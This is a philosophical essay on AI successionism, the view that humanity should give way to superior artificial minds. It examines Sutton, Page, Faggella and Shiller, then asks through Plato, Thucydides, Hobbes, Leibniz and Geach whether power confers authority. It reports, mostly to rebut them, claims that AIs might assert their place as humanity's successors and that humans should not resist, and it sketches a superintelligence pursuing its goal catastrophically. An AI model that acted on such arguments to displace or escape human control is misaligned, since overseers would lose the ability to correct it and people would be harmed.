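# Whether a more powerful successor to humanity would deserve deference

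## The claim that humanity should give way to something greater

Successionism is the view that humanity should accept or welcome its replacement by superior artificial minds. *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an essay on how such ideas spread, counts as successionist any ideology that frames the replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable. The label is recent, but the idea is much older. *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, a commentary in the journal *Philosophy & Technology*, names two early exponents: the roboticist Hans Moravec, in his book *Mind Children* (1988), and Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence (AI) research, in a 1994 magazine article. In September 2025 sympathisers held an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences. Attendees included people from the AI companies Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that shape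 US policy on AI, according to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026).

Artificial minds, an alien species, or a line of enhanced humans could replace humanity as the most capable beings on Earth, and "successor" covers any of them. Each case raises the same philosophical question of whether such a being would deserve deference from humans because it was greater than they are. Philosophers of religion have also long asked whether God's power alone would make him worthy of worship, and political philosophers have asked a similar question about rulers.

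### Three premises and the word "better"

Successionists rarely write their argument out in full. A strong version has three premises:

1. A successor could far exceed humans in capability, which is the power to achieve one's aims, whatever those aims are.
2. A being that so far exceeds humans is better than humans.
3. The worse ought to give way to the better.

If all three premises hold, humans ought to give way to such a successor when one appears. Each premise has some support. The human brain evolved under tight constraints on energy and skull size, so it would be odd if it marked the upper limit of what a mind can do. People already rely on the other two premises when they rank themselves above other animals. Asked why humans may clear a colony of rats to build a hospital, many would point to human reason, science and art. If those abilities put humans above rats, it seems inconsistent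 for humans to reject the same ranking when it puts them below a successor.

The argument is valid only if "better" means the same thing in the second premise as in the third. In this debate it has at least four meanings:

- *More capable*: more able to get what it aims at. Intelligence is one source of this ability.
- *Morally good*: having good aims and treating others rightly.
- *A better moral judge*: more skilled at finding out what is right, whether or not it then does it.
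- *Of higher moral status*: having interests and claims that count for more in deciding how others may treat it.

Capability, moral goodness, moral judgment and moral status are different things, as the example of a brilliant but cruel surgeon shows. Suppose she loses fewer patients than any other surgeon in the country, but humiliates her nurses and frightens the sick for her own amusement. She is more capable than her colleagues and morally worse than most of them. She might still be a fine moral judge, and the hospital's ethics committee might prize her opinions because she sees at once which treatment would wrong a patient and why. None of this changes her moral status. If she and a hospital cleaner came into the emergency department with the same wound, his pain would matter as much as hers.

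If "better" means "more capable", the second premise is true by definition, but the third becomes a rule that the weaker should give way to the stronger, which hardly anyone accepts in the case of surgeons. If "better" means "morally good", the third premise is more appealing, but the second becomes the large claim that capability brings moral goodness. A skilled surgeon need not be a good person, so that claim fails as a general rule. The orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, extends the point to minds of every kind. If "better" means "higher in moral status", the third premise perhaps has the most support, but someone then has to explain why being able to do more should make one's pain or plans count for more, which it plainly does not in a surgeon's case.

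"Give way" is ambiguous too. To defer to someone is to let that person's view or will replace one's own, which can mean believing them, obeying them or making room for them. A patient believes his surgeon when he takes her word that a lump is harmless, and obeys her when he stops eating at midnight because she told him to. He would make room for her if he gave her his house, or decided against having children so that there would be more space for hers. Her skill is an excellent reason to believe her about lumps. It is a limited reason to obey her, since he agreed to the operation and can still call it off. It is no reason to make room for her, though making room is what most successionists ask of humanity.

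### Heirs and winners

Moravec's case depends on comparing the machines to heirs. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes a passage in which human genes have fought an arms race with one another for four billion years and "have finally outsmarted themselves" by producing the machines that will replace their carriers. He sees no cause for gloom, because "the children of our minds" will flourish in a world after biology. The comparison is effective because parents expect their children to outlive them and would be distressed by the alternative. But an heir inherits because of a relation to the dead, and a burglar who is stronger than the son has no claim on the estate. If the machines are heirs, kinship entitles them to succeed us and their superiority is irrelevant.

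At Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015, Google co-founder Larry Page called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life, and Musk replied that yes, he was pro-human, according to a Business Insider report quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024). According to a Wall Street Journal essay by David A. Price, excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Page held that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, that restraining it would be wrong, and that people should "let the best minds win".

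The charge of speciesism treats a preference for one's own species as a prejudice like racism, a comparison that the moral philosopher Bernard Williams rejected. Even if the charge is correct, it only removes a reason for ranking humans first and gives no reason for ranking digital minds above them. Someone with no species preference would treat a human and an equally sentient machine as equals, and equals have no duty to vacate the Earth for one another. The phrase "Let the best minds win" seems to supply the missing reason only because "best" is ambiguous. It suggests the minds that most deserve to win, but the contest would select the minds that are most able to win.

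Astral Codex Ten tests Page's position with a hypothetical alien fleet. Scientists detect the fleet heading for Earth and learn from its messages that the aliens plan to kill all humans and take the planet's resources. The aliens are far more advanced than humans, and presumably conscious, with hopes of their own. The essay suggests that if humans found a lucky trick to defeat the aliens, even Page would probably side with humanity and want them to use it. Its reason is that beings who want to kill everyone and take their property, whatever their species, are "not as superior to us as they think". Likewise, a Native American who did not want English colonists to wipe out his people was not being racist. Like the surgeon example, the case separates capability from goodness, but between civilisations rather than within one hospital.

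Richard Sutton, a computer scientist, makes the most explicit argument from this side. He won the Turing Award in 2025 for his work on reinforcement learning, a method by which software learns from reward. That year he told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that succession to AI or AI-augmented humans is inevitable, and he argued for this in four steps. First, no government or organisation gives humanity a unified point of view, so there is no consensus on how the world should run. Second, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works. Third, they will not stop at the human level. Fourth, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power over time.

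Every step describes or forecasts a fact, and so does the conclusion. If all four steps are right, humans will lose their place, but it doesn't follow that they have a duty to give it up. A small country may be certain to lose a war without owing the invader any help. The first step is also weaker than Sutton suggests, because if succession is inevitable only as long as humans cannot agree, an agreement would make it less certain. He concedes that succession could turn out well or badly, which is important because it leaves people a choice about which successor they get, even if they can't avoid having one.

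Sutton's reasons for welcoming the change are different from his reasons for predicting it. He thinks humanity's record is poor and the present state of the world is "pretty bad". In his view, humans should not feel entitled because they were here first, and most people have never had much influence over who controls the atom bombs or the nation states. His interview with the podcaster Daniel Faggella, in Faggella's *Richard Sutton*, takes its title from that last point: "Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place". Sutton also feels that people can choose whether to regard the machines as offspring to be proud of or as strangers to be horrified by.

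Patel answered that kinship is a weaker reason to accept a successor than Sutton supposes. The Nazis were human, and anyone who learned that the next generation would be Nazis would hesitate to hand over power to them. A bad present also doesn't justify accepting whatever replaces it. A Russian in the 1900s might have had good reason to want the tsar gone and still have wanted to know what the Bolsheviks planned before supporting them. Sutton eventually replied that change should be voluntary rather than imposed, which he called a very important point. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that succession is inevitable, because people can't refuse a change that is bound to happen.

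On other occasions Sutton has asked for less. Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* summarises a 2023 session at the University of Toronto, where Sutton argued that it is arrogant to presume human goals are the best ones, that keeping powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical, and that in some contexts AIs might be more like citizens than tools. He made an exception for systems such as self-driving cars. Citizenship is a much weaker demand than succession, since new citizens share a country with the old ones. But Sutton also warned that AIs held to an inferior status might eventually assert their place as humanity's successors, and he urged humans not to resist their rise.

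### The argument from cosmic evolution

Sutton bases the forecast on a view of the universe's history, which he asks people to consider from the universe's perspective rather than a human one. He told Patel that this perspective shows four great stages: dust ends in stars, stars make planets, planets can give rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed entities. He regards the last as a major transition because living things copy themselves without understanding how they work. People, for example, can make intelligent children without understanding what intelligence is. He argues that designers who do understand it can change it in new ways and at new speeds, and that the minds they design will design others.

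Some people draw a recommendation directly from this history. Sutton's *The future of AI*, the abstract of a talk, describes AI as the inevitable next big step in the universe's development, "in which case it should be embraced". BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* reports him as saying that part of humanity's role in the universe is to create intelligent machines. Effective accelerationism ("e/acc"), a movement that the physicist Guillaume Verdon founded in 2022, goes further. Verdon calls it a "meta-religion" that has faith in the universe's drive toward more intelligent systems, and the movement holds that people should assist that drive by building advanced AI as fast as possible.

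Sigal Samuel, who reported on the New York symposium for Vox, objects that this reasoning assumes the universe has a purpose. She writes that value is always value to someone, not value from a cosmic vantage point, and that humans are valuable to humans. Her objection applies especially to the word "role." If nobody assigned humanity a role, saying that its role is to build its replacement means only that it may well do so.

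Even if the universe has been developing towards intelligent machines, that doesn't make them its purpose, just as rivers run to the sea without that being what they are for. If some maker had intended the universe to end in machines, we would still have to ask whether the intention was good before deciding to help. David Hume noted in the eighteenth century that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is, and the argument from cosmic evolution is an unusually clear example of trying to derive one from the other. The usual list of stages is also selective. It leaves out mass extinctions and the very long decline that physicists expect, at the end of which no star burns. Nobody infers a duty to hasten that decline, though it is a later stage than AI. People who tell the story as one of progress have already decided that intelligence is worth having and picked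 out the episodes in which it grows. Intelligence may be a good standard, but it needs its own defence, and the sequence of stages doesn't provide one.

A reader's comment on the LessWrong post *Alignment and succession* puts the successionists' reply well. Another being could have more of whatever quality people say makes humans valuable, such as consciousness, creativity or love, and replacing humans might then be the best outcome by those people's own standard. If they refuse to name a quality and rely on the fact that humans happen to be in charge, their argument rests on strength and fails when something stronger arrives. Samuel's point offers a partial way out. If value is always value to someone, there is no single scale for ranking humans and machines. But a conscious machine would be someone too, and its life would have value to it, so both humans and the machine would have a stake.

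### What a successor would need to be worthy

Some in the movement require little or nothing of the successor except that it be more capable. Page's slogan includes no other requirement. An e/acc website quoted in Astral Codex Ten disclaims any affinity for biological humans "or even the human mind structure". At drinks after the New York symposium, a researcher from a major AI company told Vox that it would be all right if humans did not survive, because AIs had learned from human text and the human spirit would in some sense live on. A library also preserves human text, so it would meet the researcher's standard too.

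Others set conditions for giving way. Faggella, an AI market researcher who organised the symposium, coined the phrase "worthy successor" for the kind of AI he would want to inherit the future. His definition, as quoted in TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*, lists greater capability and intelligence first. In his symposium talk, which Vox reported, he gave the moral weight to consciousness, by which he meant being able to have experiences and to bear moral value. He suggested that nothing anywhere may be rarer or more precious. He compared humans to a torch that carries this flame for now, and asked why they should not let AI take it over if AI could spread it much further and reach kinds of bliss and moral worth beyond human imagining. Faggella also chose the title "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside" for *Martin Rees*, an interview with the British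 cosmologist.

Requiring a successor to be conscious would rule out a powerful machine with no inner life, but the requirement is weaker than it looks, since the cruel surgeon is conscious too. If a successor has experiences, that is a reason to count its interests, but it doesn't show that the successor would treat others decently or that its interests should displace theirs. The torch image is also loaded. People can light a new torch from one that is burning low and throw the old one away without wronging it, but whether persons may be treated as carriers in that sense is the point in dispute.

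An Astral Codex Ten essay gives a longer list of conditions. The successor should be conscious, consist of many distinct individuals rather than one hive mind, and have art, science, philosophy and curiosity. A machine "ruthlessly optimized" for a single goal might lack some of these. The successor should also not want to replace humans by force. According to the essay, such AIs probably won't appear by default, and merging with the machines probably won't solve the problem. In chess, for about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, a human and a program together could beat a program alone, but now the human adds nothing. A newsletter from the research organisation Forethought describes the most demanding version of the claim, in which humans hand the future to AIs that pursue the good. The newsletter acknowledges that the result might look alien, but argues that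 the default future is probably poor and that human values will drift over long stretches of time anyway. It also suggests a bargain in which present human values govern the nearby region of space while distant regions are used to produce as much value as possible.

Those who set such conditions have implicitly given up the second premise, that a more capable being is therefore a better one. They also require the successor to be good, or conscious, which has to be checked separately. This makes their position much more defensible than Page's, and it means that, on their view, the arrival of a superior intellect would not by itself show that humanity should give way.

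### Shiller's case for artificial replacement

The most careful argument for giving way comes from the philosopher Derek Shiller, and it depends very little on capability. His paper *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) considers which beings would have the best lives. Shiller assumes that humans will be able to build minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness, emotion and whatever freedom of will humans have. He also assumes that it will be comparatively easy to leave out the faults that evolution left in humans, such as ageing, insatiable desires, cruelty and bias against outsiders. Evolution favoured what helped human ancestors survive, whether or not it made them happy, so there is little reason to expect human lives to come near the best possible.

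Shiller starts from a principle that most people accept, that it is wrong to improve one's own well-being by doing far greater harm to future generations, even when the choice affects who those future people will be. For example, it is wrong to keep warming the climate for profit, even though the people who suffer will exist only because of that choice. His Future Beneficence Principle is the counterpart for benefits. It holds that people should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when they can do so at a comparatively small sacrifice to themselves, even if this changes who comes to exist.

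Many would accept the first principle but reject the second, because they think making lives worse is forbidden while making them better is optional. Shiller replies that this distinction fails over long periods. If a choice determines which people will exist, neither option makes any particular future person worse off than they would otherwise have been. Each option brings a different group into existence at a different level of well-being. A ban on lowering well-being can then only mean a ban on choosing the lower overall level, which is the same as a requirement to choose the higher. He adds that almost every large policy does some harm in the far future, so a morality that counted those harms but gave no weight to benefits would forbid nearly everything.

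Shiller argues that because land, energy and effort are finite, the beneficent course is to spend them on artificial creatures once those creatures can live significantly better lives than humans on the same resources. This leads to the Artificial Replacement Thesis, that humans should at that point "engineer the extinction of the human race". The proposal is milder than this wording suggests, since Shiller rules out force and suicide. Each generation could be smaller than the last, and the final humans would have their artificial progeny for company. Anyone who wanted natural children might still have a right to them. He leaves open whether replacement is an obligation and claims only that it is the "good and decent thing" for the species to do.

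"Better" here means better *off*, which is not one of the four senses. He also describes the successors as good, deeply caring and respectful, but only because he assumes that their makers can ensure this. So the thesis covers only successors whose character humans have chosen. It doesn't support making room for a being just because it arrives stronger than humans and asks them to, and it gives no reason to believe or obey such a being.

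Shiller's argument is probably weakest in how it assesses the harm of extinction. He counts mainly the discomfort of the last generations, and he regards the wish for humans to always exist as an understandable attachment with no weighty justification. If the continuation of humanity matters in its own right to people now alive, the loss is great and his principle does not apply. He also mentions a thesis he considers about as plausible as his own, that humans should eradicate all animal life on Earth to free resources for artificial minds. Some readers will see this as a bold consequence, while others will take it as evidence that well-being per unit of resources is the wrong thing to measure. His reply to the objection that perfect lives would be shallow is stronger, since a designer could leave in some imperfections and obstacles worth overcoming.

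*Why I am not a successionist*, a forum post, develops the doubt by comparing two cases. In the first, humans descend from ape-like ancestors, and nobody minds. In the second, chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become very clever and morally good, then peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. The llamas are better on nearly every count, but the chimpanzees still seem to have lost something that our ancestors did not. The example is not quite fair to Shiller, who would want the chimpanzees to consent, but it illustrates that descent differs from replacement even when the successor is good. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher argues that making artificial offspring could add meaning to human lives, partly because it matters that human-like lives continue after one's own death. Humans could gain this meaning without going extinct.

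### Successors as a last resort

The writer who gives the llama example makes one exception: if human extinction were nearly inevitable, building a worthy successor would be worth a try. *Human Extinction and AI* (Lavazza and Vilaça 2024) develops this into a full proposal. It starts from the opposite view to Page's, that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value and their disappearance would be a loss for the universe. It draws on the philosopher Guy Kahane, who argues that if nothing outside the Earth has intrinsic value, then life on Earth has all there is, and humans, who contribute most to that value, have the greatest cosmic significance. Lavazza and Vilaça argue that if irreversible climate change or an incurable virus were slowly bringing extinction closer, it would make sense to save some of this value by passing it to heirs.

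The heirs should be conscious or at least rational. Lavazza and Vilaça imagine humanoid robots that learn to reproduce particular people by watching them, as a mother in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun* hopes that a robot will one day carry on as her sick daughter. A machine-learning algorithm would help choose which human traits to keep and which antisocial ones to leave out. They admit that such robots would probably not be conscious as humans are, but think a world of them would still preserve part of what had been lost. The robots might behave morally, even make sacrifices, and might one day restart life from its chemical components. Humans owe these successors no deference. They are worth making because of what they would carry over from humans, and they would take a place that humans are about to leave anyway.

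A dangerous superintelligence, an AI far beyond human intellect and out of human control, might destroy both humanity and its planned successors. Lavazza and Vilaça answer that a large enough network of successors might stop it. If it won, they argue, it could count as a "super-successor", since humans had created and educated it and it would incorporate much of what they had been and done. They compare the superintelligence to Cain, who killed his brother and whose descendants included good people and bad.

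*AI Successors Worth Creating?* rejects both answers. If engineers could build a network able to stop a rogue superintelligence, they would already have solved AI safety, and the network could prevent the extinction as well. The super-successor would also probably lack the qualities that the proposal requires. In the standard scenarios, the dangerous system is powerful and typically non-conscious, and it pursues a goal that humans gave it in a way they never foresaw. The commentary's example is a system told to cure cancer that gives everyone cancer in order to find the cure sooner. Its makers built it as a tool, and there is little reason to expect a tool to become conscious or decent just because it has become strong enough to kill its users. Lavazza and Vilaça say that nobody can know whether it would be the successor people wanted. The fact that humans made it is weak evidence that it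 would be, since humans also gave it the goal that went wrong.

The commentary is also doubtful about gentler unconscious successors. Few people would choose to live extra years as a sleepwalker with no awareness, even if the sleepwalker became a superb pianist. A planet of unconscious programs like AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, seems to hold little of value, even if each program reached new heights in its field. On this view, the proposal makes a stronger case for conscious successors. But that case depends heavily on being able to tell which machines are conscious, and Lavazza and Vilaça themselves report that advanced language models could easily pass one leading behavioural test for consciousness, unless their training prevented it.

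## Whether power gives a right to be obeyed

If Sutton's forecast is right, the most intelligent beings will keep gaining power until nobody can stop them, and humans will have to do much of what those beings want. Whether humans would also have a duty to obey is a separate question, because authority is a right to rule that puts others under a duty to obey, while power is only the ability to make them comply. An armed robber has the power to make a shopkeeper empty her till, but he has no authority over her, so she doesn't wrong him if she hides half the notes.

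Some serious thinkers have held that superior strength itself gives a right to rule. Their view is easy to dismiss in the case of a robber, whom the police can overpower, but harder to dismiss when the gap in strength is larger. At least two philosophers have thought that the impossibility of overpowering an almighty God is enough to settle whether to obey him.

### Callicles and the strength of numbers

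The best-known ancient defence of the idea is in Plato's *Gorgias*, a dialogue from the early fourth century BC. Socrates has just led Polus, a teacher of rhetoric, to admit that doing wrong is worse than suffering it. Callicles, an ambitious Athenian, thinks Polus agreed only out of embarrassment, and accuses Socrates of switching between two standards, nature and convention. Callicles says that doing wrong is more shameful by convention, but suffering it is more shameful by nature, because only a slave, who can't protect himself, puts up with being wronged.

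Callicles says the convention comes from the weak, who are the majority and write the laws to suit themselves. Because they are inferior, in his view, they are glad to have an equal share and call it unjust to take more. They catch the strongest children young, like lion cubs, and tame them with talk of fairness. But now and then a man has enough force to break loose, and "our slave rises in revolt and shows himself our master". Callicles regards this as natural justice. As evidence he cites the animals, the Persian king Xerxes' invasion of Greece, the invasion of Scythia by Xerxes' father, and Hercules, who drove off Geryon's cattle without buying them or receiving them as a gift.

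Socrates asks whether the better, the superior and the stronger are the same people, or whether someone could be better yet weaker. Callicles says they are the same. Socrates replies that the many are stronger than any one man, which is how they hold him in check with their laws. If the stronger are the better, the laws of the many are the laws of the better, and so they are fair by nature. But the many believe that equal shares are just and that doing wrong is more shameful than suffering it. On Callicles' view, then, these beliefs are also true by nature, and the strong man has no grounds for complaint when the many restrain him.

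This argument shows only that Callicles can't make strength the standard and then object to the people who turn out to be strong. It doesn't prove that equal shares are just, since the same steps would have made human sacrifice fair by nature if the many had favoured it. His own examples count against him, since Xerxes' father withdrew from Scythia without a victory and an alliance of Greek cities defeated Xerxes. By his standard, the right to govern belongs to whoever can assemble the larger coalition, and it changes hands whenever an alliance falls apart. Jean-Jacques Rousseau concluded in *The Social Contract* (1762) that if force makes right, anyone who can disobey safely may do so rightfully. Such a right adds nothing to force, because it disappears just when a ruler would need to appeal to it.

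But Socrates' reply depends on the many being stronger than the one. It would not apply to a successor more powerful than all of humanity combined, because no coalition could restrain it. Callicles would have to say that the successor's will was just by nature, and he could say so without contradicting himself, so rejecting his conclusion would require a different argument.

Callicles soon drops the claim that strength alone gives a right to rule. He protests that he never meant a pack of strong-bodied slaves could make law by gathering together. He now defines the superior as the more excellent and, when Socrates presses him, as the wiser. In his view, one wise man is often superior to ten thousand fools and ought to rule them and have more than they do.

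Socrates answers Callicles with the example of a doctor. A group of people, some strong and some weak, share a stock of food and drink, and the doctor knows best what each of them should eat. That is a good reason to let him distribute the food, but not to give him the largest share, and if he has the weakest constitution he should get the smallest. By Callicles' reasoning, the best weaver should have the biggest coat and the best shoemaker the biggest shoes. Callicles wants to treat being put in charge of something as being entitled to keep it, and these examples separate the two. Even a successor that managed the Earth's resources superbly would not be entitled to them for that reason.

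Callicles then changes his definition again, so that the superior are those who are wise in public affairs and manly enough to carry out their plans. Socrates points out that the definition has gone from "stronger" to "wiser" to "manlier." Callicles goes on to say that such people should let their desires grow as large as possible and have the courage and intelligence to satisfy every one. His "wisdom" is therefore the capability to get what one wants, which is close to the strength he started with. Whether a more admirable kind of wisdom would give someone a right to govern is a separate question, which belongs with the discussion of legitimate authority.

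### Thrasymachus and the shepherd

Thrasymachus, another teacher of rhetoric, is more cynical. In the first book of Plato's *Republic*, he says that justice is nothing but the advantage of the stronger. Every government, he argues, whether democratic or tyrannical, makes laws that serve itself and calls it just to obey them. While Callicles thinks the strong have a real right that convention hides, Thrasymachus thinks talk of right is one of the means by which the strong get their way. He also thinks a just man mostly benefits someone else to his own detriment.

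Socrates points out that rulers make mistakes. If a ruler orders something that will harm himself, a just subject who obeys acts against the advantage of the stronger. Thrasymachus replies that a ruler in the strict sense never errs, just as a doctor who misjudges a case isn't at that moment acting as a doctor. Socrates answers that, in the same strict sense, a doctor looks after the sick and a ship's captain looks after the sailors, so a ruler must look after the people he rules. Thrasymachus scornfully asks whether Socrates supposes that shepherds fatten sheep for the good of the sheep.

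Thrasymachus' answer is a good one, because someone can be skilled at managing others and still manage them in order to eat them, and Socrates' appeal to what doctors do can't rule that out. But the answer doesn't support the shepherd's authority. A sheep that understood the arrangement would have a reason to try to escape. If Thrasymachus is right about human governments, their subjects are in the same position, and once they see what "justice" amounts to, their only reason to obey is fear of punishment. His theory undermines the duty to obey the strong, so a successor could not base a claim to deference on it.

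### What the Athenians did not claim at Melos

Thucydides gives the harshest example of this kind of reasoning in the fifth book of his history of the war between Athens and Sparta. In 416 BC an Athenian fleet landed on Melos, a small island and Spartan colony that had tried to stay neutral. Thucydides presents the negotiations as a dialogue, which he composed himself. The Athenian envoys open by saying that they won't make speeches about their right to an empire or about any wrong that Melos has done them. They say that questions of justice arise only between parties who can compel each other, and that otherwise the strong do what they can and the weak put up with it.

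The Melians say that the gods may help them because their cause is just, and that Sparta will help them out of kinship. The envoys answer that Sparta takes no risks for others, and that gods and men rule wherever they have the power to. The Melians also argue that fairness is in Athens' own interest, because an empire that abandons it when strong cannot appeal to it if it falls. The envoys were not persuaded, and Melos refused to surrender. After a siege, the Athenians killed the men they captured and sold the women and children as slaves. Eleven years later, Athens lost its last fleet. The historian Xenophon reports that nobody in the city slept the night the news arrived, because the Athenians expected to suffer what they had done to the Melians and others.

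A weaker party can ask whether it could win, whether it would be prudent to submit, and whether it has a duty to submit. The Athenian envoys argue at length about the first two, and they were probably right about both. The Melians could not hold out alone, and paying tribute would have been far better than what happened to them. But the envoys never claim that Athens' power gives it a right to be obeyed. They set aside the question of duty at the start, and none of their later arguments would answer it.

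The Melians could have had good reason to surrender to Athens without owing it obedience. If they had surrendered and a Spartan fleet had arrived the next day, they could have joined the Spartans without wronging Athens. An oath of loyalty might have changed that, though many people would deny that a promise made under threat of massacre is binding. Even if it were, the duty would have come from the promise rather than from Athens's power.

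Prudence can also create a duty, but not one owed to the stronger side. The leaders of Melos were responsible for its children, and perhaps they owed it to the children, not to Athens, to surrender. Similarly, a government facing a successor it could not defeat might owe it to its citizens to surrender, but the successor would have no grounds for complaint if the government found a way to avoid surrendering.

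### Hobbes on irresistible power

Athens could lose, and eventually it did. The case is harder if the stronger party could never lose. Thomas Hobbes published *Leviathan* in 1651, after the English civil wars, and in most of the book he bases a ruler's right on agreement. People who fear one another consent to a sovereign who can keep the peace. In chapter 31, *Of the Kingdom of God by Nature*, he turns to the one ruler who needs nobody's consent. He denies that God's right to rule comes from having created people, as if they owed him obedience out of gratitude. It comes from his "irresistible power", and the argument runs like this:

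1. By nature everyone has a right to everything, including a right to rule over everyone else.
2. No human is strong enough to make good on that right, so for their own safety people lay it aside and set up a sovereign by common consent.
3. A being with irresistible power would have had no reason to lay the right aside, because it could have ruled and defended everyone as it saw fit.
4. Such a being therefore keeps the right, and dominion over all people belongs to it by nature.

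Hobbes's argument is cleverer than anything Callicles offers. In Hobbes's account, everyone has the right to begin with, so he doesn't have to explain how power creates it, only who never loses it.

The trouble is in the word "right". Earlier in *Leviathan*, Hobbes defines the right of nature as a liberty, the freedom to use one's own power to preserve oneself. One person's liberty puts no duty on anyone else. If two castaways are each free to take the only coconut on the island, neither wrongs the other by taking it, and neither has to let the other have it. If God's right is of this kind, God wrongs nobody by ruling, but humans don't wrong God by trying to escape that rule either. In an earlier book, *De Cive* (1642), Hobbes tried to supply the missing duty by arguing that one sort of natural obligation arises when the weaker party despairs of resisting and cannot help but yield. But the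 shopkeeper with the gun in her face is in the same position, and calling her situation an obligation doesn't give the robber any authority.

Hobbes says in the chapter that being in someone's power doesn't make one a subject. God's power extends to beasts, plants and stones, but calling that a kingdom is only a metaphor. A king governs by words, with promises for those who obey and threats for those who don't, so his subjects must be able to recognise his commands as his. Hobbes concludes that atheists are not God's subjects, and neither are people who think God takes no interest in what humans do. They are God's enemies, but remain as much in his power as anyone else, since by denying him they "may shake off their ease, but not their yoke". This is an odd result for a theory that rests God's right on power, because power alone gives God enemies he may crush rather than subjects. A successor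 that steered humans by rearranging their surroundings, as engineers steer a river, would not be reigning over them in Hobbes's sense.

Hobbes finds support in the Book of Job, in which a blameless man loses his children, his wealth and his health. Job's friends infer from his suffering that he must have sinned, but Job insists that he is innocent. When God speaks, he asks Job, "Where wast thou when I laid the foundations of the earth?" and doesn't accuse him of anything. Hobbes takes this to mean that God's power alone justifies the affliction. He adds that God could justly have made Adam die even if Adam had never sinned, as he afflicts other living creatures that cannot sin.

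Hobbes's reading has the merit of not blaming the victim, and God does tell the friends that they were wrong. But Hobbes stops halfway through the verse. In the King James Bible it continues, "declare, if thou hast understanding", and the speeches that follow are full of things that Job doesn't know, such as when the mountain goats give birth. On this fuller reading, God is telling Job that he doesn't know enough to judge how the world is run. That is an argument from superior knowledge and would have to be assessed as one, so it would not help a being that was merely strong.

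Even if Hobbes's argument succeeded, it would apply to very few beings. It requires power that nobody can resist, and earlier in *Leviathan* he says that even the weakest man can kill the strongest by plotting in secret or joining with others. That is why no human keeps a natural right to rule. A successor that humans could seriously hurt by acting together, even if they suffered terribly in doing so, would be in the same position as a human king and, by Hobbes's reasoning, would have to obtain their agreement.

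### Leibniz's evil ruler of the world

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz attacked this view of God in *Meditation on the Common Concept of Justice*, an unfinished work from around 1702–3. He begins by asking, as Plato did, whether things are good and just because God wills them or whether God wills them because they are good and just. Leibniz takes the second view. He thinks principles of right are like the truths of arithmetic and logic, which nobody's will can change. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz*, he grounds justice in reason and not in the will of a superior, even when the superior is God.

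Leibniz gives several reasons for rejecting the view that "just" means only "willed by the most powerful being". If it did, people who praise God for acting justly would be praising him merely for acting. A God who put his will in the place of reasons would also be acting as tyrants do. Leibniz then imagines that the world is ruled by an invisible, intelligent and enormously powerful being who is evil. People might have to honour this being in the hope that it would do them less harm, but it would still be evil. And if power made someone just, powerful people would be just in proportion to their power, which experience contradicts. He says that Hobbes defends nearly the same position as Thrasymachus, and that both confuse what someone can do with what he ought to do.

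Hobbes could reply that he never defined justice as whatever God wills. He says only that God has the right to reign, and he lists justice, equity and mercy separately among the laws of nature that people owe one another. But he also says that people who call God "good" or "just" mean to show how much they admire him and how ready they are to obey, not to describe him. If so, the subjects of Leibniz's evil ruler would have to call that ruler "good" and "just" too, and nothing in their words would distinguish it from a good God. John Stuart Mill later refused to call such a being good, even under threat of hell.

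Leibniz's argument establishes that power doesn't make a ruler just. Someone could accept that and still hold that people must obey an unjust ruler who is strong enough. Leibniz's example makes this hard to believe, because the people in it seem to have no reason to comply except fear. But the example alone can't persuade a philosopher who thinks that fear of an almighty being is reason enough.

### Geach's defence of power-worship

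In *The Moral Law and the Law of God* (1969), the English Catholic philosopher Peter Geach replies to people who think God's commands make no difference to morality because God would command only what was right anyway. He concedes that people know lying is bad without any help from God. He also concedes that they use this knowledge to test supposed revelations, since a message from a deity who saw nothing wrong with lying would be worthless.

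On Geach's account, God becomes relevant when someone asks why they should never do something such as lie, whatever the consequences of refusing. Geach thinks the only rational answer to "Why shouldn't I?" appeals to something the questioner wants. He rejects a bare sense of duty as an answer, because a young Nazi who keeps machine-gunning refugees until he himself bleeds to death has a very strong one. Ordinary prudence can show that people need virtues such as courage and honesty, much as they need their eyesight, but it can't show that one must refuse to lie when a lie would prevent a catastrophe. Geach's answer is that God forbids such acts altogether. He argues that everyone who sees that lying is generally bad has thereby received the prohibition, just as a driver who reads a parking sign has received the regulation, even if he thinks a neighbour put the sign up.

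Geach calls it insane to ask why anyone should obey God's law. He says it made sense for Prometheus to defy Zeus, because Zeus hadn't made him and had only limited power over him. Defying an almighty God, he argues, is like trying to cheat a man who holds the mortgage on your whole business and knows what you are doing. He cites King Nebuchadnezzar, who learned that he needed God's favour even to keep his wits through a blasphemous sentence. Geach expects philosophers to call this "plain power-worship" and agrees that it is. He adds that worshipping the supreme power frees people from cringing before earthly rulers, who can't harm them unless God permits it.

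Geach says he isn't claiming a supreme moral duty to obey God, so he has not shown a duty in the ordinary sense. In his mortgage example, cheating the creditor is foolish because the creditor knows about it, and wrong because the money is his. Geach argues only from the foolishness. If the creditor stopped paying attention, cheating him would no longer be foolish, but it would still be wrong.

He would probably answer that the complaint assumes the idea of duty he has just rejected. If every good reason to act appeals to something the agent wants, he has left nothing out. This position is consistent, but it makes his conclusion weaker than it sounds, because he has argued only that nobody could gain by defying God. A prisoner who refuses to denounce a friend may know that her jailers will get the name from someone else and punish her anyway. She wants to avoid betraying him herself, and she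 succeeds for as long as she stays silent. An almighty jailer could take away even her ability to refuse, but that wouldn't show that she had been wrong or irrational to refuse while she could.

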